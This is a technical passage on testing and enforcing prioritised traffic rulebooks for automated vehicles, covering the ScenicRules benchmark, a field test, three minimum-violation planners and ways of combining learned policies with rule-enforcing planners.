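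A rule check can also be stricter than the law. In the pass/fail test by Xiao and colleagues, a hand-drawn trajectory broke only the minimum speed rule, with a violation score of 0.682, but failed because the planner found a trajectory with a lower score, 0.539. The planner was given the future movements of every other road user, information no driver has. Xiao and colleagues accept that the test could fail too many trajectories and propose a "provisional pass" for close cases.

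### Two independent tests

*ScenicRules*, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, lets testers run an agent in closed loop and score it against a rulebook that the agent's developers did not write. The rules fall into seven groups. The default order, from highest to lowest, is:

| Group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Prevent direct harm to road users |
| Road compliance | Keep the car where the road layout allows it to be |
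| Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother, for example through clearance |
| Social interpretability | Make the car's movements predictable to others |
| Precautionary | Reduce risks that may arise later |
| Progress | Reach the destination |
| Comfort | Give passengers a smooth ride |

The researchers describe each scene in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements. A program might put another car in the opposite lane and leave its speed open between 7 and 10 m/s. With up to three other road users, more than a million combinations of positions and manoeuvres are possible. The researchers chose 100 scenes with two other vehicles and 100 that also include a pedestrian. They picked each new scene to be as different as possible from those already chosen, so every scene they left out differs from at least one chosen scene in no more than two features.

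They added 27 near-accidents from collision reports on self-driving cars in California. A language model turned a summary of each report into a Scenic program, and the programs usually needed only small corrections.

A search program ran 30 simulations of each scene, or 6,810 per agent in total, and used the results to steer later runs towards settings that caused violations. One agent was a conventional program that follows a given path. The other was a policy trained by reinforcement learning that came with MetaDrive, the simulator used for the tests.

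| Scenes | Runs with a violation (%): conventional | Runs with a violation (%): learned | Average error: conventional | Average error: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6 | 96.9 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4 | 97.7 | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0 | 92.7 | 0.265 | 0.105 |

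The error weights each broken rule by 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. It runs from 0, when the car breaks no rule, to 1, when it breaks them all. In common scenes without pedestrians, the share of runs with a broken rule was 20 percentage points higher for the learned agent than for the conventional program, but their average errors were almost the same, so the agent's extra violations were probably of low-ranking rules. In near-accidents, the conventional program did much worse on average, perhaps because it cannot leave its given path to avoid a vehicle.

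These figures don't measure how often the agents would break the law in everyday traffic, because the search looked for failures and a single violation of any rule counts, even one about comfort. The blocked car would fail either way, since crossing the line breaks the rule on keeping to the correct side of the road and waiting breaks the rule on progress. The benchmark also cannot express who should give way. In one scene, the tested car drives straight on and hits an oncoming vehicle that is turning left. Chang and colleagues say the tested car failed to yield, although a driver who turns across oncoming traffic normally has to give way.

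The learned agent did not train on this rulebook, so the test does not show whether rewards based on the rules help. A fair test would compare two agents that differ only in their reward. It would count violations of each rule separately and include scenes where the lawful choice is to wait.

The field test by Jian and colleagues was closer to the law as written, because its monitor checked requirements derived from legal provisions. In each of the 15 test situations, the monitor received the exact movements of the car and of the virtual traffic around it. Some systems failed to give way to emergency vehicles, to oncoming traffic at junctions without lights, and to pedestrians on crossings. Some drove for a long time astride a dashed lane marking, like the car in the example with the faulty check. The researchers suspect that many systems treat other road users as physical objects and do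 not represent who has legal priority. Because the traffic was virtual, the test did not measure whether a car's cameras would have noticed a real pedestrian, so any perception failures would be in addition to these.

### Enforcing the order while the car drives

Better tests can reveal violations but can't prevent them. A reward only discourages violations during training, and the trained policy may still commit one in an unfamiliar situation. One response is to move the priority order from the reward to a planner, which applies it on the road each time the car chooses a trajectory.

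Xiao and colleagues turn each rule into a limit on the car's controls. In a simplified version, the margin by which the car keeps a rule may shrink each second by no more than its current size. If the car is 2 metres above the minimum gap, it may close in at up to 2 m/s. At half a metre above, it may close in at up to 0.5 m/s, and at the minimum it may not close in at all. A car that starts out compliant then stays compliant, as long as its brakes and steering can meet the limit. The researchers use a more elaborate version because a car cannot change its speed instantly.

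If no control action meets every limit, the planner relaxes the least important rules first. With three levels, it starts by trying to satisfy every rule, then relaxes the lowest level, then the middle level alone, then both, and only after that the top level. It also penalises the size of each relaxation, so a relaxed rule still affects the plan.

The on-road version detects objects within 20 metres and plans 10 seconds ahead, assuming that other road users keep their current controls. Rules about pedestrians or parked vehicles become active only when the car detects one. This limited view makes the car slower. In one scene, it violated the minimum speed rule by 0.62, compared with 0.44 when the planner had full information. Computing time is a bigger problem. Following the lane on an ordinary curved road with this kind of planning took one to two seconds per step, in which a car at 10 m/s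 travels 10 to 20 metres. A method that looks less far ahead took about 4 milliseconds but followed the lane less accurately. The researchers expect faster software to make the slower method considerably quicker.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, replace the repeated attempts with a single search. They round each rule's violation to a whole number and join these numbers into one long number, with the most important rule first. Two trajectories can then be compared like 2019 and 1999, by the first digit that differs. The top two of their 12 rules are yes-or-no and need one binary digit each, while the other ten have 32 levels and need five digits each, so the whole order fits into 52 binary digits. Debreu's result about continuous scores does not apply to these rounded ones. The drawback of rounding is that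 two different violations of a rule tie if they round to the same number, and the ranking then depends on a lower rule.

The planner tries about 11,000 candidate trajectories for the next three seconds, concentrating on the most promising, and assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. Halder and colleagues tested it on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. A plan took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for optimising one rule after another. The slower method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where it found one, the two methods produced almost equally good trajectories. But the planner is meant to update its plan every 0.2 seconds, and 0.38 seconds on a workstation is about twice that.

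Much depends on how well the car predicts what other drivers will do. At a simulated junction, the car planned to cross because it expected a waiting driver to stay put. The driver pulled out, and the car had to brake hard, though it avoided a collision. A planner that had allowed for the driver's impatience might have approached more slowly.

Wongpiromsarn allows for such uncertainty in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*. The algorithm divides the possible manoeuvres into boxes of similar ones and evaluates the risk of the manoeuvre at the centre of each box. It also needs a limit on how quickly risk can change between similar manoeuvres. Suppose the risk at the centre is 5 and the risk elsewhere in the box is within 2 of that. If the algorithm has already found a manoeuvre with a risk of 2.5, it can discard the box, because every manoeuvre in it has a risk of at least 3. It splits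 the remaining boxes and moves on to the next rule. It can stop at any moment and return the best manoeuvre found so far, with a bound on how much better the optimum could be.

In a simulated motorway merge, the rules covered, in order of priority, collisions, braking forced on the car behind, a three-second gap and comfort. The starting plan forced the car behind to brake slightly harder than the threshold allowed. Within 22 milliseconds, the algorithm found a plan that met the thresholds of the top three rules and reduced the excess over the comfort threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. However, the threshold for the three-second gap allowed an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst 10% of cases, so a car could satisfy the rule with a gap of one second.

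| | Xiao and colleagues | Halder and colleagues | Wongpiromsarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered by a plan | 10 s | 3 s | 5 s |
| Assumption about others | Keep their current controls | Keep a constant velocity | Respond in one of several ways, each with a set probability |
| Computing time | 1–2 s per step | 0.38 s per plan | 0.05 s, without risk evaluations |

The 50-millisecond budget for the merge does not include the time needed for about 370 risk evaluations. Each evaluation that involves other drivers uses 200 simulations of the merge, in which the driver behind might react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. These simulations probably take far longer than the algorithm itself. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces them in practice, but the bound on the result does not yet account for the network's errors. The limit on how quickly risk can change is also only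 an estimate from samples, with a safety factor.

### Rewards and enforcement compared

Even when enforcement makes a car satisfy the encoded check, the check may still differ from the law. The car that waited behind a parked vehicle because its rulebook had no goal was controlled by a planner, not a learned policy. In Halder and colleagues' introductory scene, a car has to be back in its lane eventually, so it passes a broken-down vehicle. Their 12-rule version requires the car to stay in its lane throughout and ranks this rule sixth, while keeping to the schedule ranks last, so the blocked car would wait. Their ambulance rule, as printed, applies to any ambulance nearby and doesn't mention a siren, so a car might leave its lane for an ambulance that isn't responding to an emergency.

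A planner's guarantees are also conditional. Its trajectory is guaranteed to respect the rules' priority order only if its predictions and perceived facts are correct and its search succeeds. A search that samples trajectories may miss the best one. Even this conditional guarantee is more than a reward can provide. Halder and colleagues note that learned methods run fast but typically lack formal guarantees.

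In principle, the learned approach has better foresight. A three-second plan is far too short to cover overtaking the lorry before the sign, whereas a value function has no such fixed limit. But the motorway experiment showed only a small gain, which may not have come from learning. A planner could also look further ahead, but this would take more computation and its predictions would be less reliable.

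The learned policy also has the advantage of needing less computation on the road, because it does most of its computing during training and then runs its network once per action. None of the three planners has yet been shown to complete its whole calculation in the time available between decisions.

Changing a rule is much easier with a planner than with an agent trained on rewards. When a car crosses from Britain into France, or a new law takes effect, an engineer can replace the planner's formula or the order of its rules without retraining anything. Someone still has to test the new rulebook, since one changed priority can alter many choices. An agent trained on rewards must also be retrained, unless the changed value is one of its inputs. A policy that receives the speed limit as an input can adapt to a new limit, but it will not obey a kind of rule that was never part of its reward.

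Enforcement therefore suits rules that depend on a few clear facts and the next few seconds, such as those on red lights and solid lines. Learning is more useful for getting into a good position early, when a mistake causes delay or discomfort and the planner can still prevent a violation.

### Using both

A learned policy could propose a trajectory for the planner to improve. The search by Halder and colleagues starts from a plan with no steering or acceleration commands. If it started from a trajectory proposed by a trained agent, it might need far fewer samples, and the planner would still use the rulebook to choose between the results. Wongpiromsarn's method starts from a smooth curve that doesn't account for surrounding vehicles, and a learned proposal could replace that curve too.

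Learning can also estimate what the planner cannot calculate in time, such as the risk of each manoeuvre or, using a critic, what will happen after the plan ends. These estimates should count for less than what the planner can check directly. Otherwise, if a critic wrongly predicts a violation ten seconds ahead, the car could commit a definite violation now to avoid it.

Combining the agent with a planner that corrects its unlawful proposals makes testing harder. If the planner corrects every such proposal during training, the agent has little incentive to learn the rules and may depend on the corrections. It will then drive badly whenever the planner runs out of time or receives wrong facts. If engineers add the planner only after training, its corrections can take the car into situations the agent never met in training. Testers can detect both problems by running the agent with and without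 the planner and counting how often the planner overrules it.
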